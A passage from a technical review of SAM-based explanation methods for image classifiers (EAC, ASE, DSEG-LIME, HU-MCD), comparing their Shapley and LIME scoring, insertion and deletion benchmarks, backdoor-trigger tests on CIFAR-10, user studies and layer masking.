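| Linear model | 78.11 | 14.08 | 36 s | 74.86 | 14.36 | 67 s |
| PIE without the shared layer | 50.40 | 32.87 | 288 s | 42.86 | 38.36 | 250 s |

The shared layer clearly helps. PIE could in principle learn the same last layer without it and do equally well, so the low scores probably mean that training did not find good weights. The case for PIE over the plain linear model is weaker. On ImageNet, PIE scores less than 4 points higher on insertion and takes almost seven times as long to compute, although on COCO it scores 12 points higher.

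PIE is also closer to a linear model than its description suggests. *Improving the Explain-Any-Concept by Introducing Nonlinearity to the Trainable Surrogate Model* (Zaval and Ozer, 2024) points out that $h$ is a single linear layer. The classifier's last layer is also linear, apart from the final step that converts scores into probabilities. Each segment therefore adds a fixed amount to each class's score, regardless of which other segments are visible. For example, PIE cannot represent a wheel that raises the score for "bicycle" only when the frame is also visible. Much of Sun and colleagues' criticism of LIME, that a linear surrogate is too simple to imitate a deep network, therefore applies to PIE as well.

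Zaval and Ozer added a second trainable layer to $h$, with a nonlinear function between the two layers. On 10,000 ImageNet images, the best version raised insertion from 84.04 to 85.60 and lowered deletion from 23.56 to 22.10, and it took 255 seconds instead of 250. The results on COCO were similar. A version that used a sigmoid as the nonlinear function did worse than the original on all four tests. The modest gains suggest that PIE's simplicity lowers its performance only slightly on these tests, which reward a good ranking of the segments and do not check the size of the values.

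The values are the surrogate's Shapley values, so they may be wrong for the classifier. They add up to the change in the surrogate's output, which can differ from the change in the classifier's. Sun and colleagues do not report how closely PIE's predictions match the classifier's on masked images outside PIE's training set. A user could easily measure this by setting aside some of the masked images during training.

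### How often a surrogate is needed

Sun and colleagues' figure of 24 hours for the original classifier depends heavily on their choice of 50,000 samples. An image with 15 segments has only 32,768 combinations of segments, and running the classifier once on each gives the exact Shapley value of every segment without a surrogate. This takes about four times as many runs as RISE uses for the same network. For images with up to 15 segments, a surrogate may save some time, but it is unnecessary and adds a source of error.

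SAM often returns more segments than that, and 50,000 runs can't cover every combination of even 16. Sampling on the classifier itself can still be practical. Revealing 30 segments one by one in a random order takes about 30 runs and gives one marginal contribution for every segment. A thousand such orders take about 30,000 runs. Since a marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, the standard error of each value is then at most about 0.03. That is accurate enough to separate a dog at 0.658 from grass at 0.158, but it may not be enough to rank two segments with nearly equal values.

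The estimate also depends on how the samples are drawn. If each segment is switched on or off by a coin toss, about 96% of the samples from 30 segments show between 10 and 20 of them, and almost none show a segment on its own. The average then estimates a different quantity from the Shapley value, which gives every size of combination equal weight. Sun and colleagues state how many combinations they sample but not how they choose them.

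They also say that the original classifier, with slightly fewer samples, scored much lower than the surrogates, but give no figure. This would be strange, because the surrogates learn only from the classifier's outputs. Shapley values computed on the classifier should be at least as faithful unless the sampling was too sparse or went wrong.

Later work has managed without a surrogate. Kong and colleagues fix the number of segments in advance, keep it small and compute the values on the classifier itself. Hasic and Krivic (2025), in *Understanding Image Classification Prediction with Any Segment Explanation*, presented a simpler method, Any Segment Explanation (ASE). As Hasić, in *Towards Explainable Image Classification*, describes it, ASE combines the masks of SAM and SAM 2 and treats everything they leave uncovered as one further segment. It gives each segment the score

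$$s_i = \big[u(\{i\})-u(\varnothing)\big] + \big[u(C)-u(C\setminus\{i\})\big]$$

which is the gain from showing the segment alone plus the loss from hiding it alone. This takes two runs of the classifier per segment.

In the example with the dog, half of this score is 0.66 for the dog, 0.16 for the grass and 0.065 for the ball, almost the same as the Shapley values. KernelSHAP, an established way of estimating Shapley values, gives some reason to expect the extremes to be informative. It fits a linear model to sampled combinations and gives the greatest weight to those that show very few segments or nearly all of them. With 30 segments, the formula in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* gives the combinations that show just one segment about eight times the total weight of those that show 15. But ASE never tests the combinations in between, and Hasić concedes that it ignores how concepts depend on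 each other.

On 10,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet50, ASE scored 91.10 on insertion and 8.99 on deletion, compared with EAC's published scores of 83.40 and 23.80. ASE took 1.6 seconds per image, while EAC took 60. With a vision transformer, however, the two methods were almost level on insertion, and with MobileNet-v2, a small network designed for phones, EAC did slightly better on deletion. ASE changed the segments as well as the scoring, so these results do not isolate the effect of dropping the surrogate, but they do show that a method can score well on these tests without estimating Shapley values.

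### Choosing which segments to show

Once every segment has an estimated value $\hat\phi_i$, EAC has to decide which ones belong in the explanation. Sun and colleagues define the best explanation as the set of segments with the largest total value:

$$E = \arg\max_{E\subset C}\sum_{c_i\in E}\hat\phi_i$$

Every segment with a positive value increases this total, so the rule keeps all of them and removes only segments that count against the predicted class. In the example, all three values are positive, so the best set is the dog, the grass and the ball, and the explanation is the entire original image. The sign $\subset$ may mean that at least one segment must be left out. In that case, the best set is the dog and the grass, with a total of 0.817.

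The pictures Sun and colleagues publish are much more selective. For a photograph of a train, EAC highlights the train. The other segments may have had negative values, or the pictures may come from a different rule, such as showing only the few highest-ranked segments. The introduction to their released code names the largest version of SAM as the default but does not describe a selection rule.

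A user can avoid the problem by keeping only the smallest set of segments that reaches a set limit, such as 70% of the total. In the example, that would be the dog alone, with 75%. The problem doesn't affect the insertion and deletion tests because they use only the ranking.

### Results on insertion and deletion

The main experiment compared EAC with seven other methods on a ResNet50. Three use gradients or something similar. Integrated gradients (IntGrad) adds up the gradients along a straight line from a blank reference image to the real one, GradSHAP is a related method that approximates Shapley values, and DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image. The other four were KernelSHAP, LIME, CRAFT and feature ablation, a simple form of masking.

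| Method | ImageNet insertion | COCO insertion | ImageNet deletion | COCO deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | 83.40 | 83.40 | 23.80 | 16.64 |
| LIME | 76.64 | 79.03 | 25.31 | 17.34 |
| DeepLIFT | 75.24 | 78.20 | 25.26 | 17.03 |
| Feature ablation | 70.19 | 72.26 | 37.33 | 26.54 |
| IntGrad | 68.77 | 65.04 | 36.21 | 30.07 |
| GradSHAP | 64.66 | 61.11 | 41.00 | 34.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 64.54 | 54.57 | 26.58 | 20.05 |
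| CRAFT | 60.40 | 51.49 | 54.66 | 44.93 |

EAC has the best score in every column. Sun and colleagues write that DeepLIFT came second on insertion and that EAC led it by 8.2 points on ImageNet and 5.2 on COCO. But by their own scores, LIME came second on both datasets, which reduces EAC's lead to 6.8 and 4.4 points. On deletion, DeepLIFT did come second, and EAC led by only 1.5 and 0.4 points. EAC's scores varied by less than 0.1 between runs, so its ranking is not due to chance in a single run. The methods without randomness had identical scores in every run, so the runs must have used the same images. The variation between runs therefore does not show how much the results would change with different images.

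Zaval and Ozer's rerun of the original EAC provides some independent support, with ImageNet scores of 84.04 on insertion and 23.56 on deletion, close to the published figures. It also makes it harder to explain why PIE's deletion score on ImageNet was 12.47 in the comparison of surrogates, about half the 23.80 of the main experiment, although both are supposed to describe EAC on the same network. Random sampling cannot produce such a gap. Sun and colleagues may have used different images for the two experiments, so it is safer not to compare scores between them.

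Sun and colleagues divided each image into superpixels and had every competing method score those, so the gradient methods did not produce ordinary pixel heat maps. They tried different superpixel sizes for LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, and chose a setting within the range where these did well. This is a reasonable way to give all the methods regions to rank, but the experiment therefore compares SAM's segments with superpixels. It did not include Grad-CAM or RISE, two of the best-known heat map methods. Three further variants turned pixel scores into regions by shrinking and expanding the highlighted areas. They scored between 9 and 22 on insertion, so that technique is poor, and beating it is little evidence that SAM's segments are good.

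EAC also differs from the other methods in both its regions and its scoring. Sun and colleagues did not run EAC's scoring on superpixels, or DeepLIFT on SAM's segments, so it is unclear how much of EAC's advantage comes from each. In a separate comparison by Hasić on a ResNet50, Monte Carlo Shapley values over superpixels scored 82.27 on insertion with one superpixel algorithm and 80.66 with another, not far below EAC. Their deletion scores, 24.16 and 23.79, were practically the same as EAC's. They took 25 and 36 seconds per image. The test images may not have been the same, and results differed on other networks. On a ResNet18, a smaller relative of the ResNet50, EAC's published insertion score is 12 points higher than the better superpixel result. Even so, careful Shapley estimates may account for much of EAC's success on the ResNet50.

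The supplement to Sun and colleagues' paper repeats the experiment with three more networks. On ImageNet, EAC led LIME on insertion by 13 points for both a vision transformer and MobileNet-v2, and by 23 for a ResNet18. On deletion, it led the next best method by 2 points or less for all three. EAC's advantage is therefore mainly in making the class recognisable with few segments, and less in finding the segments whose removal harms recognition most. This advantage comes partly from the size of the segments. On ultrasound scans, Kong and colleagues found that EAC scored best on insertion while revealing almost the whole image within three steps.

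### Finding a planted trigger

Nobody knows for certain what a classifier relied on in an ordinary photograph. In one experiment in the supplement, Sun and colleagues did know, because they had carried out a backdoor attack on the classifier themselves. Such an attack tampers with a network so that a particular pattern, called the trigger, makes it predict a class the attacker chose. A faithful explanation method should rank the trigger among the most important regions of an image that contains it.

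Sun and colleagues used two known attacks, BadNet and TrojanNN, on a ResNet18 that classified CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images. They removed each method's three highest-ranked regions from 250 images with triggers and measured how often the attack still worked. Before the removal, both attacks succeeded 99% of the time.

| Method | BadNet success after removal | TrojanNN success after removal |
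|---|---|---|
| EAC | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| Feature ablation | 47.0% | 9.8% |
| DeepLIFT | 54.2% | 9.4% |
| LIME | 57.4% | 11.0% |
| IntGrad | 61.8% | 12.2% |
| GradSHAP | 62.2% | 12.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 91.0% | 65.0% |

This is better evidence of faithfulness than the insertion scores, since it does not depend on anyone's idea of what the classifier ought to use. The lead on BadNet is large, but the size of the regions matters, as in ACE's deletion test. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 by 32 pixels, so three of SAM's segments could cover most of it, including the trigger. Sun and colleagues do not report how much of each image they removed, or whether the network recognised the correct class afterwards. Either result would show whether EAC had singled out the trigger or just removed most of the image.

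### Which explanation people preferred

Sun and colleagues tested intelligibility on 100 images from ImageNet and 100 from COCO. They produced eight explanations of each image, one from EAC and seven from other methods. They then recruited six graduate students in related fields and trained them for about 15 minutes. For each image, three students saw the explanations in random order, and each chose the one they found most understandable. Each student judged 100 images in about 45 minutes, or about 27 seconds per image.

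At least two of the three students agreed on 184 of the 200 images, and they chose EAC for 137 of these (74.5%). The paper gives the runner-up, DeepLIFT, seven images (7.7%), but that is its result for COCO alone. DeepLIFT won 13 images (7.1%) over both collections. EAC's lead among these students is far too large to be due to chance, but six people with similar training are a small group, and their preferences may not match those of doctors or other users.

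The students were choosing between a cleanly outlined object and, often, scattered pixels or fragments of superpixels, so their preference for the object is unsurprising. They did not have to use the explanations for anything, such as predicting how the classifier would respond to a changed image or finding the cause of a mistake. Sun and colleagues say that EAC "correctly" highlights the train in their example, but the photograph alone cannot show whether the classifier relied on the train or on the rails beneath it.

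## DSEG-LIME: explanations that go from whole objects to their parts

EAC needs the classifier's last layer to build its surrogate. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, built on LIME, which needs only the classifier's outputs. Their method, DSEG-LIME (for "data-driven segmentation"), replaces LIME's superpixels with SAM's segments and arranges them in a tree. An explanation can then begin with a whole airliner and go on to its body or wings. Each concept is a segment of one image and may contain smaller segments that are also concepts.

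### How LIME scores a region

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain one prediction of any classifier. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the image and hide a random selection of superpixels in each. By default, LIME tosses a coin for each superpixel and fills the hidden ones with their average colour.
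3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the list of visible superpixels. Its coefficients are the importance scores.

The linear model $g$ is the one that minimises the weighted squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi(z_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-g(z_i)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z_i)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(\mathbf{1},z_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

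Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th masked copy, and $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's output on it. The vector $z_i$ has a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each hidden one. $D$ is the distance from $z_i$ to the vector of ones, which represents the original image. The width $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) worked out what the coefficients mean. If all copies had the same weight, a region's coefficient would be the average output with the region visible minus the average output with it hidden. In the example photograph, this gives 0.66 for the dog, 0.16 for the grass and 0.06 for the ball, almost the same as the Shapley values.

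Methods that show or hide regions of an image cannot explain everything a classifier does. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro" because of the tint of the whole image. Such methods cannot reveal this cause, however well the regions follow the objects.

### Why the choice of regions affects stability

LIME alters copies of the image at random, so two runs on the same image can produce different scores. In their survey of LIME and its variants, *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) list stability among the method's main problems, along with fidelity and use in specialised fields.

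With more regions, LIME has to estimate more coefficients from the same number of copies. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's scores converge as the number of copies grows, but the number their proof requires rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by 128. This is an upper limit, and LIME may need far fewer copies in practice. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) describes a related problem, in which LIME switches off about half of a large number of small superpixels and the classifier's output may hardly vary from copy to copy, leaving the linear model little to learn from.

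The weights can also cause instability. *GLIME* (2023) shows that most copies can receive weights so small that the regularisation term, a penalty on large coefficients, dominates the fit. How serious this is depends on the settings. If $D$ is the Euclidean distance and $\sigma$ is 1, a copy with ten hidden superpixels has a weight of about 0.00005. Under the default settings that Garreau and Mardaoui describe, which use a different distance, a copy with half its superpixels hidden still has a weight of about 0.5.

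Cutting an object into pieces also lowers the score of each piece. Garreau and Mardaoui consider a detector that responds only when a certain shape is completely visible. If the shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel scores 1. If it is spread over $p$ superpixels, each scores about $1/2^{p-1}$, or 0.125 when $p = 4$, even if one contains only a sliver of the shape. Scores this small are hard to distinguish from the random variation between runs.

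In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of regions affects LIME's explanations on scanned documents. They ran LIME repeatedly and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The average was 0.432 with Quickshift, LIME's default superpixel algorithm, 0.792 with SLIC, a common alternative, and 0.933 with boxes drawn around the text. A plain grid of 4 by 4 cells reached 0.975, although its cells don't correspond to meaningful parts of the document. Stability in this experiment therefore seems to depend more on having few regions than on having meaningful ones. Meaningful regions mattered more for faithfulness, with the text boxes scoring 0.764 on insertion and the grid 0.589.

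The regions can matter more than the formula that scores them. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested over 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 ImageNet images in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*. They scored explanations by the difference between two areas, one from hiding the least important pixels first and one from hiding the most important first. Replacing a grid with SLIC raised LIME's score from 15.0 to 17.4. With SLIC fixed, the LIME, SHAP and RISE formulas scored within 0.6 points of each other. They did not test SAM's segments, but their result is a good reason to try better regions before inventing another formula.

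### Building the tree

DSEG-LIME leaves LIME's scoring as it is and changes the preparation of the regions:

1. SAM segments the whole image, using its standard grid of points.
2. The method discards segments smaller than 500 pixels. In a photograph of 500 by 400 pixels, that is 0.25% of the area.
3. It compares the remaining segments in pairs and arranges them in a tree, with wholes above their parts.
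4. It takes the segments at the top of the tree, which are not part of any other segment.
5. It assigns each uncovered area to the nearest of these segments.
6. LIME scores the resulting regions.
7. If the user wants more detail, the method splits the $k$ most important segments into their parts, fills the gaps again and runs LIME a second time. The user chooses $k$.

The tree depends on a measure of overlap that has a direction:

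$$\mathrm{overlap}(s_1,s_2)=\frac{|s_1\cap s_2|}{|s_2|}$$

This is the share of segment $s_2$ that lies inside $s_1$. Suppose a car covers 10,000 pixels and a door 1,500, of which 1,450 lie inside the car. The share of the door inside the car is 1,450/1,500, or 0.97, while the share of the car inside the door is 1,450/10,000, or 0.145. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the door becomes a part of the car and not the reverse. IoU would be 0.14 in both directions, so it could not be used to tell the whole from the part.

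The printed pseudocode compares each pair of segments only once and divides by the size of whichever comes first in the list. If the car came first, the pseudocode would calculate only 0.145 and fail to identify the door as part of the car. An implementation has to check both directions or sort the segments by size.

The second round is most useful when the whole object is too broad an explanation. Knab and colleagues give the example of an image of a cross between a horse and a zebra, which the classifier labelled "zebra" with a probability of 0.17. The first round highlighted the entire animal, which does not explain why the classifier preferred "zebra" to "sorrel", a type of horse. The second round highlighted areas with zebra-like stripes. For a photograph of a banana, SAM found no parts, so both rounds gave the same explanation.

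### Results with one level

In the main experiment, Knab and colleagues explained the predictions of EfficientNetB4, a network trained on ImageNet, for 100 images they had selected. Three of the images came from an image generator. They compared DSEG-LIME with LIME using four superpixel algorithms: SLIC, Quickshift, Felzenszwalb and Watershed. They adjusted these algorithms to produce about as many regions as SAM, on average 21 per image, and ran the classifier on 256 masked copies of each image. Each explanation consisted of at most three regions with unusually high scores.

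The results below are for standard LIME. The first nine rows count images out of 100, and higher is better.

| Measure | DSEG | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation: the explanation alone keeps the class | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Deletion: removing the explanation changes the class | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| Single deletion: the class survives when a background replaces the less relevant regions | 63 | 36 | 19 | 29 | 24 |
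| Preservation after adding noise | 76 | 72 | 58 | 62 | 71 |
| Deletion after adding noise | 68 | 40 | 32 | 39 | 48 |
| Preservation, tested on EfficientNetB3 | 64 | 54 | 49 | 49 | 54 |
| Deletion, tested on EfficientNetB3 | 69 | 49 | 39 | 42 | 47 |
| Result changes when the network's weights are random | 74 | 68 | 70 | 69 | 67 |
| Result changes when the predictions are random | 86 | 81 | 76 | 87 | 79 |
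| Gini coefficient: inequality of the scores (higher is better) | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Incremental deletion (lower is better) | 1.12 | 0.81 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Compactness: size of the explanation (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Variation between 16 runs (lower is better) | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Time in seconds | 28.5 | 16.1 | 28.6 | 15.9 | 15.7 |

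DSEG-LIME's clearest advantage is on deletion, where it leads the next best method by 28 images. That lead is too large to be chance, but the limit of three regions probably contributes to it. If SAM outlines a dog as one segment and SLIC cuts it into six superpixels, removing three superpixels leaves half the dog in view. The result shows that DSEG-LIME can capture an object in few regions, but it is weaker evidence that the scores themselves are more accurate.

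Watershed did slightly better on preservation, but a difference of two images out of 100 could easily be due to chance. DSEG-LIME's explanations were also the largest, and it took almost twice as long as every alternative except Quickshift.

Incremental deletion works like the RISE deletion test on whole regions, but stops when the predicted class changes. With standard LIME, SLIC and Watershed score better than DSEG-LIME on this test. With three other variants of LIME that Knab and colleagues tried, DSEG-LIME's score fell to between 0.44 and 0.50, the best of any segmenter. This is puzzling, because changing the variant barely affected the other segmenters' scores and made little difference to DSEG-LIME's other results. The same drop occurred with every other classifier. Knab and colleagues do not explain it, so the low figures are not yet a sound reason to prefer DSEG-LIME.

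Stability improved only slightly, from 0.011 or 0.012 to 0.010. This fits the results on scanned documents, since all the methods had about the same number of regions. In a separate test against Quickshift, an average of 2.6 regions had scores that changed sign between runs with DSEG-LIME, compared with 31.3 with Quickshift. But Quickshift had more regions in that test, so more scores could change.

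Matching the number of regions makes the main comparison fairer, but it does not ensure that each superpixel algorithm performed at its best. On biological images, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found that tuning Quickshift improved LIME's explanations by about 37% over the default settings.

Knab and colleagues repeated the experiment on three more classifiers. Again with standard LIME, DSEG-LIME led SLIC on deletion by 33 images for EfficientNetB4, 16 for a ResNet-101, 8 for a vision transformer and 3 for ConvNext, a newer convolutional network. On the ResNet-101, DSEG-LIME's scores varied slightly more between runs than those of any rival.

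They also tried other segmentation networks on 50 images. With SAM 2, removing the explanation's segments from the image changed the predicted class for 34 images, compared with 21 for SLIC. DETR, an older network, also reached 34, but its explanations were more than twice as large as SLIC's. DETR also cannot supply the object parts needed to build a tree.

### The comparison with EAC

On 50 images and a ResNet, EAC did better than DSEG-LIME on most measures:

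| Measure | DSEG-LIME | EAC |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation (of 50) | 20 | 35 |
| Deletion (of 50) | 27 | 38 |
| Single deletion (of 50) | 10 | 1 |
| Stability under noise (of 50) | 20 | 34 |
| Preservation on a second network (of 50) | 17 | 31 |
| Deletion on a second network (of 50) | 25 | 35 |
| Incremental deletion (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Compactness (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.11 |
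| Variation between runs (lower is better) | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| Time in seconds | 8.0 | 326.7 |

The two methods scored almost the same on the two checks with random weights or random predictions. EAC's explanations were less than half the size of DSEG-LIME's, so their size cannot account for EAC's lead on deletion. Both methods take their segments from SAM, which suggests that the difference comes from how they score and select them. EAC's result on single deletion is strange, because that test resembles preservation except for what fills the hidden area, yet EAC's count fell from 35 to 1.

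DSEG-LIME was about 40 times faster than EAC. Knab and colleagues say that DSEG-LIME improves markedly if it is given more samples, up to a computing time comparable to EAC's, but they give no figures. They also object that EAC does not work with arbitrary models. This is a problem for users who have access only to a classifier's outputs, but it matters less to those who have the network itself, since Sun and colleagues applied EAC to a vision transformer as well as to convolutional networks.

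### Results with two levels

The second round made most results worse. On EfficientNetB4 with standard LIME, preservation fell from 77 to 63, below SLIC's 74, and deletion fell from 72 to 45, still above SLIC's 39. Incremental deletion rose from 1.12 to 1.29, variation between runs from 0.010 to 0.014, and time from 28.5 to 47.6 seconds.

Some decline is natural, because the classifier may still recognise an airliner without its body and may fail to recognise the body on its own. A lower score does not prove that the method chose the wrong part. But the explanations shrank very little, from 0.17 to 0.16 on the compactness measure, so the second round may have found few useful parts in many images. The zebra and airliner examples show what the tree can do, but the measurements provide no evidence that it makes explanations more faithful.

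### The user study

Knab and colleagues also asked 87 people to judge explanations of 20 images chosen at random from the 100. According to the main text, all the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, but according to the appendix, 59 did and the other 28 were unpaid volunteers from near the research group. For each image, participants saw the predicted class and five explanations in random order, and ranked the explanations from 1 (least effective) to 5 (most effective).

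| Segmenter | Average score | Times ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| DSEG | 4.16 | 1,042 |
| Felzenszwalb | 3.25 | 253 |
| SLIC | 3.01 | 150 |
| Watershed | 2.59 | 205 |
| Quickshift | 1.99 | 90 |

DSEG-LIME came first in 60% of the 1,740 rankings. The study is much larger than EAC's, and the preference is clear. However, Knab and colleagues asked participants which images "best explain the concept" that the classifier had predicted. As with EAC, people probably favoured a clean outline of the object, whether or not the classifier had relied on it. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may differ from how the model works. Participants saw only single-level explanations, so the study does not show whether people find the parts helpful.

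### What the tree can miss

The second round splits an object into parts only if the whole object scored high in the first. This saves time, but a decisive part can belong to an object with a low score. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, for a linear classifier, a region's coefficient is the sum of the contributions of its pixels, so parts with opposite effects cancel out. Suppose a man's bow tie raises the probability of "bow tie" by 0.30 and the rest of him lowers it by 0.27, so that the man as a whole scores 0.03. If a curtain behind him scores 0.05 and the method splits only the top segment, it will test the folds of the curtain but not the bow tie.

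Using a threshold to decide which regions to split would reduce the risk. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) also works from large regions to small ones, but splits every region whose Shapley value exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, such a rule would split the man in this example, but not an object whose total was negative. Users of DSEG-LIME could instead split every object that has parts, but they would then have more regions to score and would need more masked copies to keep the scores stable.

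Small details can disappear even earlier, when the method drops segments under 500 pixels. Knab and colleagues tried limits from 100 to 2,000 and chose 500 as a compromise between keeping detail and leaving gaps, but they did not measure how the limit affected the explanations. Telnoff and colleagues' experiment on 60 scanned documents shows what can go wrong when a small detail does not get its own segment. Some of the documents had printed identification codes that classifiers are known to use as a shortcut. When LIME used text boxes as segments, it ranked the code first in 15 documents. When it used SLIC segments, which tend to merge the code with its surroundings, the code was among the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39.

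Filling the gaps creates a different error. If SAM outlines a car but not the road beneath it, the method may attach part of the road to the car. Hiding the "car" then hides that part of the road too, so the car gets credit for both. Knab and colleagues concede that this step makes the concepts less distinct. Treating the uncovered pixels as a separate background segment, as ASE does, would be safer, though it would add one region.

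The second round may make this worse. In the text, the method keeps the other objects when it splits the airliner, but in the pseudocode it keeps only the airliner's parts and assigns everything else to the nearest part. Taken literally, the pseudocode would attach the sky to the wings and tail.

The method also fails if SAM does not separate the objects. In a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, SAM returned the whole image as one segment, so LIME had nothing to compare. SLIC at least produced regions that LIME could score. In such cases, users can correct the regions themselves. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that segmentation with an expert's help gave better results than automatic segmentation when features were noisy or partly covered.

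## HU-MCD: grouping segments from many images into shared concepts

If EAC or DSEG-LIME highlights a person's hand in a photograph of a frog, the user learns that the hand affected that prediction, but not whether the classifier generally uses hands to recognise frogs. Each segment, like a saliency map, belongs to a single image, so the user would have to compare many explanations to find out. A shared concept is a group of similar segments from many images, and a score for the group describes how the classifier treats a whole class.

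*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) presents HU-MCD, a method that builds shared concepts from SAM's masks. Like ACE, HU-MCD cuts up images and clusters the pieces by the classifier's activations, but it does almost every step differently. It takes its definition of a concept and its importance scores from MCD, an earlier method that uses no segmentation model (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023, *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*).

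### From segments to subspaces

In the published experiments, HU-MCD explains one class at a time:

1. SAM segments 400 training images of the class.
2. For each image, HU-MCD keeps the finest division it can make from masks that cover at least 1% of the image. That is about 500 pixels in an image of 224 by 224.
3. The classifier processes each segment without the rest of the image, and HU-MCD records the activations of the last hidden layer.
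4. A clustering algorithm groups segments with related activations.
5. HU-MCD turns each cluster into a concept, which it stores as a subspace of the possible activations.
6. One further subspace, the residual, collects everything that the concepts leave out.

HU-MCD sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image, which ranged from 11 for "airliner" to 20 for "police van". It therefore clusters roughly 4,400 to 8,000 segments per class. Grobrügge and colleagues prefer this rule to an arbitrary number such as ACE's 25, but it is not clear why the two quantities should match. A typical zebra photograph may have 12 segments, but the class may need many more clusters because the backgrounds differ between photographs. HU-MCD does not count clusters of 50 segments or fewer as concepts, so, like ACE, it can miss something that matters in only a few images.

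ACE uses k-means, which groups activations that lie close together. HU-MCD uses sparse subspace clustering, which groups activations that lie on the same line, plane or higher-dimensional subspace. Suppose two segments of wheels have activations (1, 2) and (3, 6), and a segment of road has (2, 1). The first wheel is closer to the road than to the other wheel, so k-means could easily group it with the road. But (3, 6) is three times (1, 2), so the two wheels lie on one line through the origin. To detect such relations, sparse subspace clustering writes each segment's activations as a weighted sum of as few other segments' activations as possible. It then links segments that appear in each other's sums and divides the network of links into clusters.

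A CAV represents a concept by a single direction, but wheels can vary in several ways, such as their spokes and the angle of view. HU-MCD therefore uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which a cluster varies most, and defines the concept's subspace with them. In experiments by Vielhaben and colleagues, a concept had 44 dimensions on average, out of the 2,048 in the last hidden layer of a ResNet50.

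HU-MCD then splits the activations of any new segment into one part per concept and assigns the segment to the concept with the largest part. The concepts have no names, so users see the segments that express a concept most strongly and have to work out what those segments have in common.

### Running the classifier on a single segment

Step 3 is harder than it sounds, because a convolutional network expects a full rectangular image. ACE's grey padding and change of scale affect the activations. Even the shape of a masked area can give something away, since a hole in the shape of sunglasses suggests sunglasses. HU-MCD instead uses layer masking, which Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) proposed in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Layer masking carries the mask through the network along with the image, so that later layers can ignore the hidden area too. At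 each convolutional layer, it works as follows:

1. Set all hidden cells to zero.
2. Fill the hidden cells next to the mask's edge with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeat until the filled strip is as wide as the layer's filter. This prevents the filter from responding to an artificial edge.
3. Apply the layer as usual.
4. Mark a cell of the output as visible if the filter covered at least one visible cell when it calculated that output.

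For a layer $g$ with a filter $k$ cells wide, the input $x$ and the mask $m$ become

$$g_m(x,m)=\big(g(\mathrm{Pad}_k(x,m)),\ \mathrm{MaxPool}_k(m)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Pad}_k$ stands for steps 1 and 2 and $\mathrm{MaxPool}_k$ for step 4. Near its end, a ResNet50 averages each feature map over all its cells. Layer masking averages over the visible cells only. If 10 of 49 cells are visible, the zeros in the other 39 would otherwise make the average almost five times too small.

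Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this on a ResNet50 by hiding more and more of each ImageNet photograph, in random order. They plotted accuracy against the share of regions hidden and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means that the masking itself disturbs the network less:

| Regions hidden | Black fill | Grey fill | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches, 16 by 16 pixels | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
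| SLIC superpixels | 0.347 | 0.418 | 0.542 |
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.395 | 0.463 | 0.551 |

The advantage is greatest for square patches, partly because scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, and the network often predicts one of those. The advantage is smaller for superpixels, which are closer to SAM's segments.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested how much the mask's shape reveals by hiding the labelled object in each photograph and measuring how often the network still named it. They then cut the mask into four pieces, moved the pieces to opposite corners and measured again. Layer masking had the lowest accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the rearranged one, so the network took the least information from the outline with this method. The result was less clear for a ResNet50 trained partly on images with grey patches. On average, that network performed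 about as well with grey or black fill as with layer masking, although it still relied on the mask's shape for some classes, such as sunglasses.

HU-MCD makes an exception for the first layer, passing the unmasked image through it and applying the mask only afterwards. SAM's masks follow an object's border closely, so padding a cut-out tyre with its own colour could erase the tyre's outline. The first filter of a ResNet50 is 7 pixels wide, so a narrow band of the surroundings affects the result. For a large background segment, this band would include the edge of the object that the mask is supposed to hide. If a mask covers more than 25% of the image, HU-MCD therefore first shrinks it by the width of the filter. Grobrügge and colleagues acknowledge that this is a practical compromise. A segment covering 24% of the image keeps its full size and still includes the band.

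### The completeness relation

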